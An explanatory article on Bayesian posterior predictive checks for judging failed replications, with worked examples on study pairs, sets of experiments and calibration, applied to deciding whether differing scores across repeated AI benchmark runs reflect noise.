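# Posterior predictive checks for irreproducible results, and their use on repeated AI benchmark runs

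## What a failed replication is, and how a predictive check looks for one

A posterior predictive check is a Bayesian method for judging whether a model fits. The analyst fits the model to observed data, simulates new data from the fitted model, and compares the two. If the observed data would be very unusual among the simulations, something in the model is probably wrong. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, trace the idea to Irwin Guttman in 1967 and its formal Bayesian definition to Donald Rubin in 1984.

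Statisticians have since applied the method to replication, which means repeating an experiment to see whether its result holds up. They use the model to predict what a repeat should look like if the original result was sound, then compare the actual repeat with that prediction.

A similar problem arises in AI evaluation. Developers and outside testers measure AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and running the same benchmark again can give a different score. The evaluator then has to decide whether the difference is noise.

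### Rerunning an analysis and repeating an experiment

Researchers can check a published result by rerunning the original analysis on the original data or by collecting new data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data.

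A rerun should in many cases return exactly the same numbers, but often it doesn't. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers and could assess the data behind 143 of them. They rated 53.6% of those as precisely reproducible and 73.5% as at least approximately so. Chance in the sampling of participants cannot explain the failures, because the reruns involved no new participants.

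When an experiment is repeated with new participants, the procedure also changes slightly and chance affects the result. Leek, Patil and Peng (2015) point out in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* that we should not expect the same numbers even from a perfect repeat. A replication fails only if its result differs too much from the original, and the acceptable difference depends on the noise in both experiments and on how far the true effect may reasonably vary between them.

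Zhao and Wen (2021) built predictive checks to detect irreproducible results, by which they mean results that do not hold up on new data. Their paper, *Statistical Assessment of Replicability via Bayesian Model Criticism*, uses "replicable" and "reproducible" interchangeably.

### Why "the repeat was not significant" is a poor test

The most common test of a replication is whether its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. By convention, a result is significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that if the true effect were zero, a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time. Press coverage of the *Reproducibility Project: Psychology*, which repeated 100 psychology studies, focused on this measure and reported that only 36% had replicated. The National Academies call this test "restrictive and unreliable".

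A replication can fail by chance. Suppose a study only just reaches significance, and another team repeats it with equal precision. If the original estimate is the best guess at the true effect, the likely results of the repeat centre on that estimate, which is at the significance threshold, so half of them fall short. Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, note that statisticians have known this for decades but that it still perplexes practitioners. The chance of success is even lower if we suspect that luck inflated the original estimate. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) likewise gives a just-significant result only a small chance of replicating, even with a perfect repeat.

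Leek and colleagues simulated the psychology project 100 times, using 73 of its studies and assuming that every original estimate was exactly right. The share of significant repeats ranged from 66% to 89%, so about a third of the repeats could miss significance even if nothing had gone wrong. The project's actual share was 36%, far below that range. Noise of this kind therefore cannot fully explain the psychology results.

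Two repeats with nearly identical estimates can get opposite verdicts because one lands just above the significance cutoff and the other just below it (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026, *The Quantification of Replicability*). A small, noisy repeat will also usually miss significance, whether or not the effect is real. Zhao and Wen sensibly conclude that an extremely noisy repeat carries almost no information and should not count as evidence against the original.

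Other criteria exist, and they give different results. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 274 claims from 164 papers and applied thirteen definitions of success to the results. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the definition. Some of the definitions pool the original evidence with the new, which makes the original look better, while others count a repeat as a failure if its result is either too large or too small. The National Academies suggest that it may be better to report a degree of replication than a pass or fail, and a predictive check initially gives a degree.

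### The parts of a predictive check

Suppose an experiment measures how much a treatment changes some outcome. Statisticians write the unknown true effect as θ (theta) and the observed data as y. The prior is a probability distribution over θ that describes how plausible each value is before the data are seen. A flat prior treats every value as equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of θ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is after the data are seen.

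The predictive distribution is the distribution of results for a new experiment, given the model and the data so far. To approximate it, the analyst draws a value of θ from the posterior, simulates an experiment with that value, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results vary because θ is uncertain and because the new experiment has its own noise. Using only the single best estimate of θ ignores the first source of variation and makes the distribution too narrow. Gelman and colleagues describe the simulated data as what would appear "if the experiment that produced y today were replicated tomorrow", with the true effect unchanged.

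The analyst compares real and simulated data using a test quantity, a number computed from the data and sometimes also from θ. For a single measured effect, the estimate itself is enough, but harder problems need a more elaborate test quantity. In a brain-scan example from Gelman and colleagues, a model predicted the number of gamma rays in each of 22,464 detector bins. The test quantity was the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual counts, each divided by the predicted count. If the model were correct, the total should have been below about 23,000, but it was about 30,000, so some part of the model was wrong.

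The predictive p-value is the probability, under the predictive distribution, of a test quantity at least as extreme as the one observed. In notation, with ỹ for simulated data and r for the data under examination:

- prior: p(θ)
- likelihood: p(y | θ)
- posterior: p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ)
- predictive distribution: p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ
- test quantity: T(y), or T(y, θ)
- predictive p-value: Pr(T(ỹ) ≥ T(r) | y)

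The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the integral is an average over all values of θ, weighted by the posterior. The last line checks for surprisingly large results. A two-sided version calculates the probability in each direction and doubles the smaller one.

In the textbook use of the method, r and y are the same data, because the analyst checks the model against the observations used to fit it. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) describes a model of US voting that assumed the same relation between income and vote in every state. Plots of its predictions against the survey data showed that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in Mississippi than in Connecticut, so the researchers rebuilt the model.

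For replication, y is the original experiment and r is the repeat, and the model makes its prediction without using r. Zhao and Wen base the prediction on a reference model, which describes what reproducible results look like, including how much heterogeneity (real difference in the effect between experiments) to tolerate.

### A worked example: 0.5, then 0.1

An original study estimates an effect of 0.5 with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.15. Another team repeats the study with the same precision and gets 0.1. The original estimate is 3.3 standard errors from zero, with a p-value below 0.001. The repeat estimate is two-thirds of a standard error from zero, with a p-value of about 0.5, so the replication failed by the significance rule.

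With a flat prior, the posterior for the true effect is a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The repeat adds its own error. Pawel and Held give the general formula: the predictive distribution centres on the original estimate, and its variance is the sum of the two squared standard errors, plus a further term if the analyst allows for heterogeneity. Without heterogeneity, the predictive standard deviation is

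√(0.15² + 0.15²) = √0.045 ≈ 0.212

and 95% of repeats should fall within 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.212, or from about 0.08 to 0.92. The observed 0.1 is just inside. It lies 0.4 / 0.212 ≈ 1.89 standard deviations below the centre, which gives a two-sided predictive p-value of about 0.06.

By the usual standard of 0.05, the repeat does not contradict the original, but 0.06 is close enough to that threshold to leave doubt. If both teams measured the same effect, the average of their estimates is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.11, which puts it about 2.7 standard errors above zero. Two experiments this noisy cannot settle whether the original result replicated. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, studied how such criteria perform at the sample sizes typical of the 274-claim project and concluded that one original and one repeat often provide too little information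 to decide.

The original study's 95% confidence interval is the wrong one to use here, because it describes uncertainty about the effect and makes no allowance for the noise in the repeat. It runs from 0.21 to 0.79, so a repeat that finds 0.1 would look like a failure. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) draws the same distinction for forecasts based on many earlier studies, between a confidence interval for the average effect and a prediction interval for the next study's estimate.

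The precision of the repeat matters a great deal. In the table, only the repeat's standard error changes. The two estimates stay at 0.5 and 0.1, and the original standard error stays at 0.15.

| Standard error of the repeat | p-value of the repeat alone, against zero | 95% predictive interval | Predictive p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.06 |
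| 0.30 | 0.74 | −0.16 to 1.16 | 0.23 |

With a standard error of 0.05, which takes roughly nine times as many participants as the original, the repeat is statistically significant and so counts as a success under the significance rule. The predictive check would flag it as inconsistent with the model, because an effect of 0.1 measured this precisely is too far below the original 0.5. With a standard error of 0.30, almost any result would pass the check, including a mildly negative one, so passing means very little.

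The flat prior leaves the original estimate uncorrected, which tends to make the prediction too high, because journals prefer significant results and significant results tend to be overestimates. Pawel and Held also offer a sceptical prior, centred on zero, which lowers the prediction by an amount that depends on the strength of the original evidence. In this example, the centre of the prediction moves from 0.50 to about 0.45 and the predictive p-value rises to about 0.09.

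Leek and colleagues applied the flat-prior calculation, on a scale suited to correlations, to the psychology project. Of the 92 repeats with a usable effect size, 72 (78%) fell inside the 95% interval or above it, which is much better than 36%. But the other 20 fell below the interval, where only two or three would be expected by chance.

### Where benchmark scores fit in

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and a run is one pass of a model through all the items. The harness is the software that prompts the model, gives it tools, executes the tasks and collects or grades the answers. Anthropic describes it as the infrastructure that runs evaluations end to end. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so changing the seed changes the program's random choices. The score is usually pass@1, the share of items the model solves on the first attempt.

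Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so a second run can solve different items from the first. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers on AI agents compute pass@1 from a single run per task. They found that the score depends on which run is used, even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness from word choice.

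A second benchmark run is a kind of replication. The evaluator reuses the items and code, as in a rerun, but the model produces new answers and the score is noisy. Given a first score and a decent estimate of the noise, the evaluator can predict a range for the second score and check whether the score falls within it.

A repeated benchmark run resembles a new experiment except that it reuses the same items. A psychologist who repeats a study recruits new people, but an evaluator who repeats a run puts the same questions to the same model, usually through the same harness and grader, which is more like giving one student the same exam twice. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy,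 which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A second run provides evidence about benchmark accuracy, but only new items can show how much the score depends on the particular questions chosen.

Confusing run noise with item noise makes a predictive check accept the wrong range of scores. Run noise is the variation between repeats on the same items under the same settings, and item noise is the variation that would come from drawing other questions. Suppose a model always solves the same 350 items of a 500-item benchmark and always fails the other 150. It scores 70% on every run, so its run noise is zero. The textbook standard error for a proportion, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), is still about 2 percentage points, because the formula treats the 500 items as a fresh random sample and so includes item noise. An analyst who used that figure in the predictive formula would accept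 any second score from about 64% to 76%, even though any score other than 70% would mean that something had changed.

Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than agreement between laboratories. If the answer key contains a mistake, every run is scored with that mistake, so the scores can match and still be wrong. Alongi and colleagues point out that in replication generally, agreement between two estimates doesn't show whether both studies captured the same real effect or repeated the same error.

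## Theory: the checks built for replicated experiments

### Box's check and Rubin's

In the 1980s, statisticians proposed two ways of checking a Bayesian model against data, and the checks for replication build on both.

George Box published the first of these checks in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). A prior and a likelihood imply a distribution of datasets, which can be generated by repeatedly drawing a true effect from the prior and simulating an experiment with that effect. Box proposed comparing the real data with this distribution before trusting any estimate. Blei (2011) explains in *Posterior Predictive Checks* that the posterior can't replace this check, because it gives the right conclusions if the model is right but looks just as precise if the model is wrong.

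Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, worked through the case of normally distributed measurements. Their prior can be read as an earlier set of data, so their check on the average compares old data with new, which is very close to checking a repeat against an original. The check divides the gap between the two averages by a standard error that includes the noise in both. In their example, the prior had a mean of 2 and carried only as much information as a tenth of one measurement. Ten new measurements averaged 4.2. The gap was just under one standard error, so the model passed the check.

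Rubin (1984) developed the second, the posterior predictive check, in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*. In this check, the analyst draws the effect from the posterior instead of the prior. Blei recounts Rubin's example of a study of several drugs. Rubin wanted to know whether the model fits those particular drugs, whereas Box's method simulates a new set of drugs each time.

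The choice of check matters most when the prior is vague. Gelman and colleagues give an example with 100 measurements that average 5.1, the largest being 8.1. The model is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior lets its centre be anywhere from −100,000 to 100,000. In Rubin's check, 149 of 1,000 simulated datasets had a maximum above 8.1, so the observed maximum is plausible under the model. In Box's check, almost every simulated dataset has a maximum in the thousands, so 8.1 looks far too small. Box's check therefore rejects the model because of a prior that the analyst chose for convenience and nobody believed.

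Gelman and colleagues then extended Rubin's method to cover test quantities that depend on unknown parameters as well as on data. Gelman recalls in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014) that the idea came out of a thesis on image reconstruction, and Rubin, the thesis adviser, recognised it as a version of the 1984 check.

### A model of reproducible results

Zhao and Wen apply both methods to replication. Their reference model has three levels. At the top is a grand effect, which is the average over all the experiments that anyone might run on the same question. Each experiment has its own true effect, which differs a little from the grand effect because the participants and circumstances differ. Finally, each experiment's estimate differs from its true effect because of noise. In symbols, with β (beta) for effects:

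- grand effect: β̄ ~ N(0, ω²)
- true effect in experiment i: βᵢ = β̄ + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ ~ N(0, φ²)
- estimate from experiment i: β̂ᵢ = βᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ ~ N(0, σᵢ²)

N(0, ω²) means a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and variance ω². Here ω (omega) is the typical size of a grand effect, φ (phi) is the amount of heterogeneity, and σᵢ (sigma) is each estimate's standard error, which Zhao and Wen treat as known.

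Two estimates can differ because of noise or heterogeneity, and Zhao and Wen argue that only heterogeneity should count against replicability. They also think requiring φ to be zero is unrealistic, since no two experiments are exactly alike. The analyst therefore has to decide how large φ may be.

### How much disagreement to tolerate

Zhao and Wen set the limit with a rule called directional consistency, under which experiments are reproducible if their true effects have the same sign as the grand effect with high probability, by default at least 0.95. For example, a drug that helps in one hospital should help in nearly all of them, though perhaps not by the same amount.

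To turn this into a limit on φ, they define γ (gamma) as the share of the variance in true effects that comes from differences between experiments:

γ = φ² / (φ² + ω²)

The probability of sign agreement depends only on γ. Zhao and Wen write it as an integral, but it has a simpler form. A true effect and the grand effect are both normal with mean zero, and the correlation between them is ω/√(ω² + φ²), which equals √(1 − γ). A standard result for two such variables then gives

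Pr(same sign) = 1/2 + arcsin(√(1 − γ)) / π

Geometry shows where the arcsine comes from. If we plot the grand effect on the horizontal axis in units of ω, and an experiment's deviation from it on the vertical axis in units of φ, the points scatter equally in every direction around the origin. The experiment's effect and the grand effect have opposite signs only when the deviation is opposite in direction to the grand effect and larger. The points where this happens fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle whose tangent is φ/ω. For the wedges to hold no more than 5% of the points, each can span at most 9 of the 360 degrees. The tangent of 9 degrees is about 0.16, so φ can be at most about 16% of ω, and γ at most about 0.024.

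The default reference model uses four levels of agreement. The last column of the table shows how much heterogeneity each level allows in a field where ω is 0.63.

| Probability of sign agreement | γ | φ as a share of ω | φ if ω = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 3% | 0.02 |
| 0.975 | 0.006 | 8% | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.024 | 16% | 0.10 |

When the grand effect is large, the rule requires experiments to agree with its sign more than 95% of the time. This is because the 0.95 is an average over all the grand effects possible under the model, and nearly all the disagreement comes from those close to zero. If φ is 0.1 and the grand effect is 0.05, an experiment's true effect has the opposite sign about 31% of the time. If the grand effect is 0.5, this almost never happens. The rule compares each experiment with the grand effect, not with other experiments. Two experiments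 can both deviate from the grand effect, so at the 0.95 limit they agree in sign with each other about 93% of the time.

Zhao and Wen offer directional consistency as a starting point for fields that have no standard, and expect better standards to replace it as knowledge grows. That seems right, because agreement in sign is a weak requirement for many purposes. An engineer who needs to know whether an effect is 0.5 or 0.3 should choose φ directly.

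### Checking a repeat against its original

Zhao and Wen's first check is for an original experiment and a designated repeat. The prediction uses the original alone.

For given values of ω and φ, the prediction is a bell curve. If the original estimate is β̂ₒ, and the standard errors of the original and the repeat are σₒ and σᵣ, then the prediction has

- mean: β̂ₒ × ω² / (ω² + φ² + σₒ²)
- variance: ω²(φ² + σₒ²) / (ω² + φ² + σₒ²) + φ² + σᵣ²

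The mean is the original estimate, shrunk towards zero. The first term of the variance is the remaining uncertainty about the grand effect. The other terms account for the repeat's own true effect and noise.

If ω is very large, the prior on the grand effect is practically flat, so the mean is the original estimate and the variance is σₒ² + σᵣ² + 2φ². Heterogeneity counts twice because the true effects in the original and the repeat can each differ from the grand effect, possibly in opposite directions.

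Take again the original study that found 0.5 and the repeat that found 0.1, each with a standard error of 0.15. With no heterogeneity, the predictive p-value was about 0.06. If we tolerate a φ of 0.1, the predictive standard deviation rises from 0.212 to

√(0.15² + 0.15² + 2 × 0.1²) = √0.065 ≈ 0.255

The repeat is now 0.4 / 0.255 ≈ 1.57 standard deviations below the centre, and the p-value is about 0.12. The 95% predictive interval widens to about [0, 1].

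Zhao and Wen's default averages over several values of φ and ω, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one of each. It uses three values for the total variance of true effects, ω² + φ², chosen to suit the size of the original estimate. In the example, they correspond to standard deviations of about 0.45, 0.77 and 1.64. Combining these with the four values of γ gives twelve versions of the model, which start with equal weight, and the prediction is a weighted average of their twelve bell curves. The original result shifts weight towards the total variances that best explain an estimate of 0.5. But each value of γ keeps exactly a quarter of the weight, because one experiment contains no information about how much experiments differ. The tolerance is therefore the analyst's assumption, which the repeat then tests.

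The default p-value for the example is also about 0.12. Pulling the prediction towards zero would by itself raise the p-value from 0.06 to about 0.08, and the tolerated heterogeneity accounts for the rest of the increase.

Zhao and Wen warn that swapping the original and the repeat may change the result, and in this example it changes a lot. If the first study had found 0.1 and the repeat 0.5, the default p-value would be about 0.03, low enough to flag. The default takes its scale from the first result, so after an estimate of 0.1 it predicts small effects and allows only small differences. With a flat prior and a fixed φ, the order doesn't matter, because the p-value depends only on the gap and the total variance. Dependence on the order makes sense when the second study was designed to test a claim from the first, but less sense when the order is accidental.

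Zhao and Wen call this check "prior predictive", which can mislead, since the prediction comes from a posterior. The posterior from the original experiment serves as the prior for the repeat, and the paper's appendix calls the same distribution a posterior predictive distribution. Unlike Box's check with a vague prior, this check uses a prior based on data.

It also deals with a common complaint about Rubin's method, that the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to criticise it. Blei addresses this by holding some data back for the criticism. A repeat is new data that was not used to fit the model, so the predictive p-value here is calibrated if the reference model is true.

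### The link to prediction intervals

The two-sided version of this check is equivalent to a prediction interval. The p-value is below 0.05 exactly when the repeat falls outside the central 95% of the predictive distribution, because less than 2.5% of the distribution then lies beyond the repeat on one side, and the p-value is double that share. A plot of the repeat against the interval therefore shows the same result at the 0.05 threshold, and readers will probably find it easier to understand.

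This equivalence supports Zhao and Wen's view that researchers who examine many pairs of studies needn't tighten the threshold for each pair, as they would in ordinary multiple testing. The interval for one study describes the prediction from that study, and it would be odd to widen it because somebody had also repeated ninety-nine other studies. Without the tighter threshold, the check will flag about five in a hundred sound pairs, so researchers running a large project can expect a few flags even if every pair is sound.

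### Very noisy repeats

Under Zhao and Wen's non-informativeness principle, a very noisy repeat must not count against the original. Their first check satisfies this principle because noise in the repeat widens the prediction without moving its centre. The table adds two rows and a column for φ = 0.1 to the earlier one. It uses the same original and repeat estimate, with a flat prior.

| Standard error of the repeat | p-value with φ = 0 | p-value with φ = 0.1 |
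|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise at all) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that some results can't be flagged however large the repeat is, a limit not stated in the principle. With φ at 0.1, a repeat that found 0.1 would not be flagged even with infinitely many participants. Its p-value would still be just above 0.05, because a larger repeat doesn't reduce the noise in the original or the tolerated heterogeneity. Before paying for a large repeat, a team should work out which results could contradict the original, since there may be very few if the original was small and noisy.

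The principle also implies that the analyst needs each estimate and its standard error separately, not just a p-value or signal-to-noise ratio for the repeat. A repeat estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.15 has the same ratio as one of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.015, and both have a p-value of about 0.5 against zero. But against an original estimate of 0.5, with no heterogeneity, the predictive p-value is 0.06 for the first and 0.001 for the second, because the second estimate is closer to zero and more precise.

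### Inflated originals

Analysts can choose the test quantity to look for a particular problem. Zhao and Wen, for example, look for original estimates inflated by journals' preference for significant results. They use the ratio of the repeat estimate to the original, and calculate the probability of a ratio at least as low as the one observed.

In the example, the ratio is 0.2. With a flat prior and no heterogeneity, the ratio check gives a p-value of about 0.03 and flags the pair, whereas the ordinary check gave 0.06 and did not. The check treats the original estimate as fixed, so dividing by it only changes the units. The p-values differ because the ratio check is a one-sided version of the ordinary check, with the whole 5% on the side where the repeat is too small. It is therefore better at catching inflated originals but cannot catch repeats that are too large.

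However, a low ratio doesn't prove publication bias, because a mistake in the original laboratory or a real difference between the participants could also produce one.

### Checking a set of experiments together

Sometimes no experiment is the original. A reviewer might collect six studies of the same question and want to know whether they agree, with the dates of publication playing no role. For this case, Zhao and Wen fit the model to all the experiments at once and apply Rubin's kind of check, which they call "posterior predictive". Each round of the calculation goes as follows:

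1. Draw values of ω and φ from the grid, favouring those that make the observed estimates likely.
2. Draw a grand effect β̄, given those values and all the estimates.
3. Draw a true effect βᵢ for each experiment, as a compromise between the grand effect and that experiment's own estimate.
4. Simulate a new estimate for each experiment from its true effect and its standard error.
5. Compute the test quantity twice, for the real estimates and for the simulated ones, using the same β̄ and φ both times.

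After thousands of rounds, the p-value is the share in which the simulated test quantity was at least as large as the real one. In *Bayesian Prior and Posterior Predictive Replication Assessment*, Zhao and Wen document PRP, an R package that runs both of their checks.

The default test quantity measures how widely the estimates spread around the grand effect:

T = Σ (β̂ᵢ − β̄)² / (σᵢ² + φ²)

Each term is a squared distance divided by the average squared distance the model predicts. If the model is right, the terms average about 1, so the total is close to the number of experiments. The formula adapts Cochran's Q, the classic test for heterogeneity across studies. Cochran's test assumes that φ is zero, so with enough data it will reject a set of experiments over differences too small to matter. Zhao and Wen's version allows for the tolerated φ, and also for uncertainty about φ, because it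 draws a new φ in each round.

The tolerance again depends on the size of the effect. For a set of experiments, the default takes the scale of true effects from the pooled estimate, plus or minus one standard error, and φ can be at most about 16% of that scale. So if the pooled effect is close to zero and precisely measured, the default allows almost no heterogeneity. Analysts who expect small average effects with real variation around them should set the grid themselves.

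In step 3, the simulated experiments keep the true effects that the model inferred for the real ones. An analysis of eight schools in course slides from UC Santa Cruz does the same, simulating each school's result from that school's own effect. The alternative is to draw new true effects around the grand effect, as if new laboratories had done the work. Gelman and colleagues call this a mixed predictive replication, and recommend choosing between the two based on which hypothetical repeat is of interest. Zhao and Wen's check on an original experiment and its repeat is mixed, since the repeat gets a new true effect.

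A check on the whole set is also more lenient, because every experiment has helped to fit the model being tested. If we treat the results 0.5 and 0.1 as a set of two, with a flat prior and no heterogeneity, a formula that Gelman and colleagues derived for this kind of model gives a p-value of about 0.12, compared with 0.06 when predicting one result from the other. The match with the earlier 0.12 is a coincidence. P-values from checks on the whole set are not calibrated, and tend to be closer to the middle of the range than calibrated ones.

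A check based on a total can also miss a single odd result. Suppose five laboratories each have a standard error of 0.15, and four find 0.45, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.55 while the fifth finds 0.10. With a flat prior and no heterogeneity, the check on the whole set gives a p-value of about 0.24, which is no cause for concern. The fifth result looks more unusual when it is predicted from the other four. Their average is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.075, so the predictive standard deviation is √(0.15² + 0.075²) ≈ 0.168. The fifth result is 2.4 standard deviations below that average, with a p-value of about 0.02. The first check misses this because the total also includes the four close results. But an analyst who tests all five laboratories in turn has five chances of a flag, so 0.02 is weaker evidence than it would be for a laboratory chosen in advance.

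Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, applied this leave-one-out check to seven trials of steroids for hospital patients with COVID-19. They used Box's method on each trial in turn, with the pooled result of the other six as the prior. The RECOVERY trial's estimated effect on mortality was −0.53 on the log-odds scale, where negative numbers mean fewer deaths, while the pooled estimate from the other six was −0.26. Given the noise in both estimates, the gap was 1.24 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.22. The lowest p-value of the seven was 0.05, for a trial with only 29 patients in which the steroid group had more deaths. The lowest of seven p-values is often about that small by chance, and Held and colleagues found no strong conflict.

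To check a set of studies for publication bias, Zhao and Wen use a different test quantity, which measures whether noisier studies report larger effects. Small studies reach significance only when their estimates are large, so if journals reject nonsignificant results, the small studies that get published will show inflated effects. The quantity comes from Egger regression, a standard method, and as with Cochran's Q, the Bayesian version allows for uncertainty about φ.

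### What the Bayesian version adds

For one original experiment and one repeat, the Bayesian version often adds little. If γ is zero and ω is very large, the check is identical to the ordinary prediction interval that Leek and colleagues used on the psychology project, and Zhao and Wen reproduced those earlier results with these settings. An analyst willing to choose a value for φ can simply add 2φ² to the variance of the ordinary interval. In the example, this gave practically the same answer as Zhao and Wen's twelve-part default.

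The result, though, depends on which quantity the analyst holds fixed when making the prior flat. If φ is fixed, raising ω gives the simple formula. If γ is fixed above zero, φ grows with ω, the interval widens without limit, and eventually no repeat can contradict any original. This is a good reason to tie ω to the data, as Zhao and Wen do.

The Bayesian version is more useful when the analyst can't name a single φ, because it averages over several plausible values. It also handles many experiments at once, and it can use test quantities with no known formula for their distribution, because it simulates the distribution. It requires no theory of what went wrong, whereas model comparison requires the analyst to build a model of irreproducible results, describing what they look like and how common they are, and compare it with a model of reproducible ones. Zhao and Wen note that researchers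 can learn this description from the data when they measure thousands of genes at once, but that it is hard to justify for a single pair of studies.

Alongi and colleagues object that predictive checks of this sort compare estimates, when the quantity of interest is the underlying effect. Their example is two pairs of 25-observation studies. In the first pair, a precise study estimates the effect at 1.0 and a noisy one at −0.11. In the second, two noisy studies estimate it at 0.79 and 0.39. A flat-prior check with no heterogeneity would flag the first pair, with a p-value of about 0.01, and pass the second, at about 0.58. But Alongi and colleagues found almost the same probability that the shared effect exceeded their threshold of 0.1, at 0.81 for the first pair and 0.80 for the second. Zhao and Wen's model also has a shared effect, β̄, but the p-value doesn't measure it. Judging whether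 the effect is real, and not only whether two studies agree about its size, also requires the posterior for β̄.

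## Theory: calibration, and what a check cannot tell

The p-values from a check on a whole set of experiments cluster around 0.5 because the check uses each result twice, to fit the model and to test it. Fitting pulls the predictions towards the data, so the data tend to look unsurprising even when the model is wrong. Zhao and Wen's check of a repeat against its original doesn't have this problem.

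### A check that always gives 0.5

Suppose an evaluator runs a benchmark five times and gets scores of 70, 71, 69, 70 and 65. The evaluator knows from long experience that scores on this benchmark vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The evaluator also puts a flat prior on the true score, meaning the average over infinitely many runs.

If the test quantity is the average of the five runs, the check is useless. The observed average is 69, so the posterior and the averages of simulated sets of five runs both centre on 69. Half of the simulated averages fall above 69, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.5. If the last score had been 20, the observed average and the centre of the posterior would both have been 60, and the p-value would still have been 0.5.

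Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, give the general formula for n measurements with average ȳ and known standard deviation σ:

p = Pr( Z > (ȳ − m) / √((1 + ρ)σ²/n) )

Here Z is a standard normal variable, m is the posterior mean, and ρ (rho) is the weight the posterior mean gives to the data rather than the prior. The numerator is the distance between the data's average and the posterior mean, so the check measures only how far the prior has pulled the estimate. A flat prior doesn't pull it at all. With any ordinary prior, the pull fades as data accumulate, and the p-value approaches 0.5. Moran and colleagues show that this happens even if the model assumes a normal distribution and the data come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces such extreme values that averages never settle down.

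### Checking the odd run

The evaluator would do better to check the last run by itself. With all five runs in the fit, the prediction for a single run centres on 69. Its variance is 4.8, the sum of 2² for the noise in that run and 2²/5 for the uncertainty in the average, so its standard deviation is 2.19. The score of 65 is 1.83 standard deviations below the centre, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07.

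If the evaluator leaves the last run out of the fit, the prediction centres on 70 and has variance 2² + 2²/4 = 5. The score is now 2.24 standard deviations below the centre, with a p-value of about 0.025, so the check flags it.

Including the run in the fit weakens the check because the low score pulls the centre down from 70 to 69. The check compares the gap of 4 points with a variance of 4.8, but the gap between a run and an average that contains it has a variance of only 2² × (1 − 1/5) = 3.2, so the check flags a sound run about 1.6% of the time instead of 5%. With fifty runs the rate would be about 4.6%. The problem therefore nearly disappears in large sets when checking a single run, but persists at any set size when checking the average.

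### Recalibrating, or holding data back

One remedy is to correct the p-value afterwards. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, simulate many datasets from the prior and the model, calculate the posterior predictive p-value for each, and find where the real p-value ranks among them. This works well for the last run. About 2.5% of sound sets of five runs would give a p-value of 0.07 or lower, so the recalibrated value is 0.025, the same as when the last run is left out. The drawback is a double simulation, since each simulated dataset needs its own fit and predictions.

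Recalibration can't fix the check on the average. Moran and colleagues point out that the simulated p-values for the average differ from 0.5 only through simulation error, so recalibration just ranks those errors. The recalibrated values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as calibrated p-values should, but they do this whether the data come from the bell curve or from the Cauchy distribution.

Moran and colleagues instead fit the model to one part of the data and check its predictions against the rest. For the Cauchy data, the chance that this holdout check rejects the bell curve approaches 100% as the data grow. They also tested it on a regression with 100 predictors and only 50 observations, where a loose prior lets the model fit the noise. The holdout check rejected the overfitted model, while the ordinary and recalibrated checks did not.

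Holding data back leaves less data for both fitting and testing, and the result depends on how the analyst splits the data. With the five runs, there are ten ways to hold back two and compare their average with that of the other three. The p-values range from 0.07 to 0.65, and none is low enough to flag a problem, because the low score is always averaged with at least one normal score. Moran and colleagues also note that the method cannot use test quantities that need all the observations together.

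Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently developed the same check and found another limit. When the test quantity is an average, a single split can catch a model that assumes too little noise but not one that assumes too much. By their formula, the check flags the model about a third of the time if the real standard deviation is twice the assumed one, but less than once in 10,000 times if it is half, and more data won't help. An evaluator who overestimates run noise will therefore hardly ever see a flag. Li and Huggins also propose a divided check, which combines the p-values from several splits. It is better at finding subtle model faults when the dataset is large, while the single split is better when there is little data or the fault is gross.

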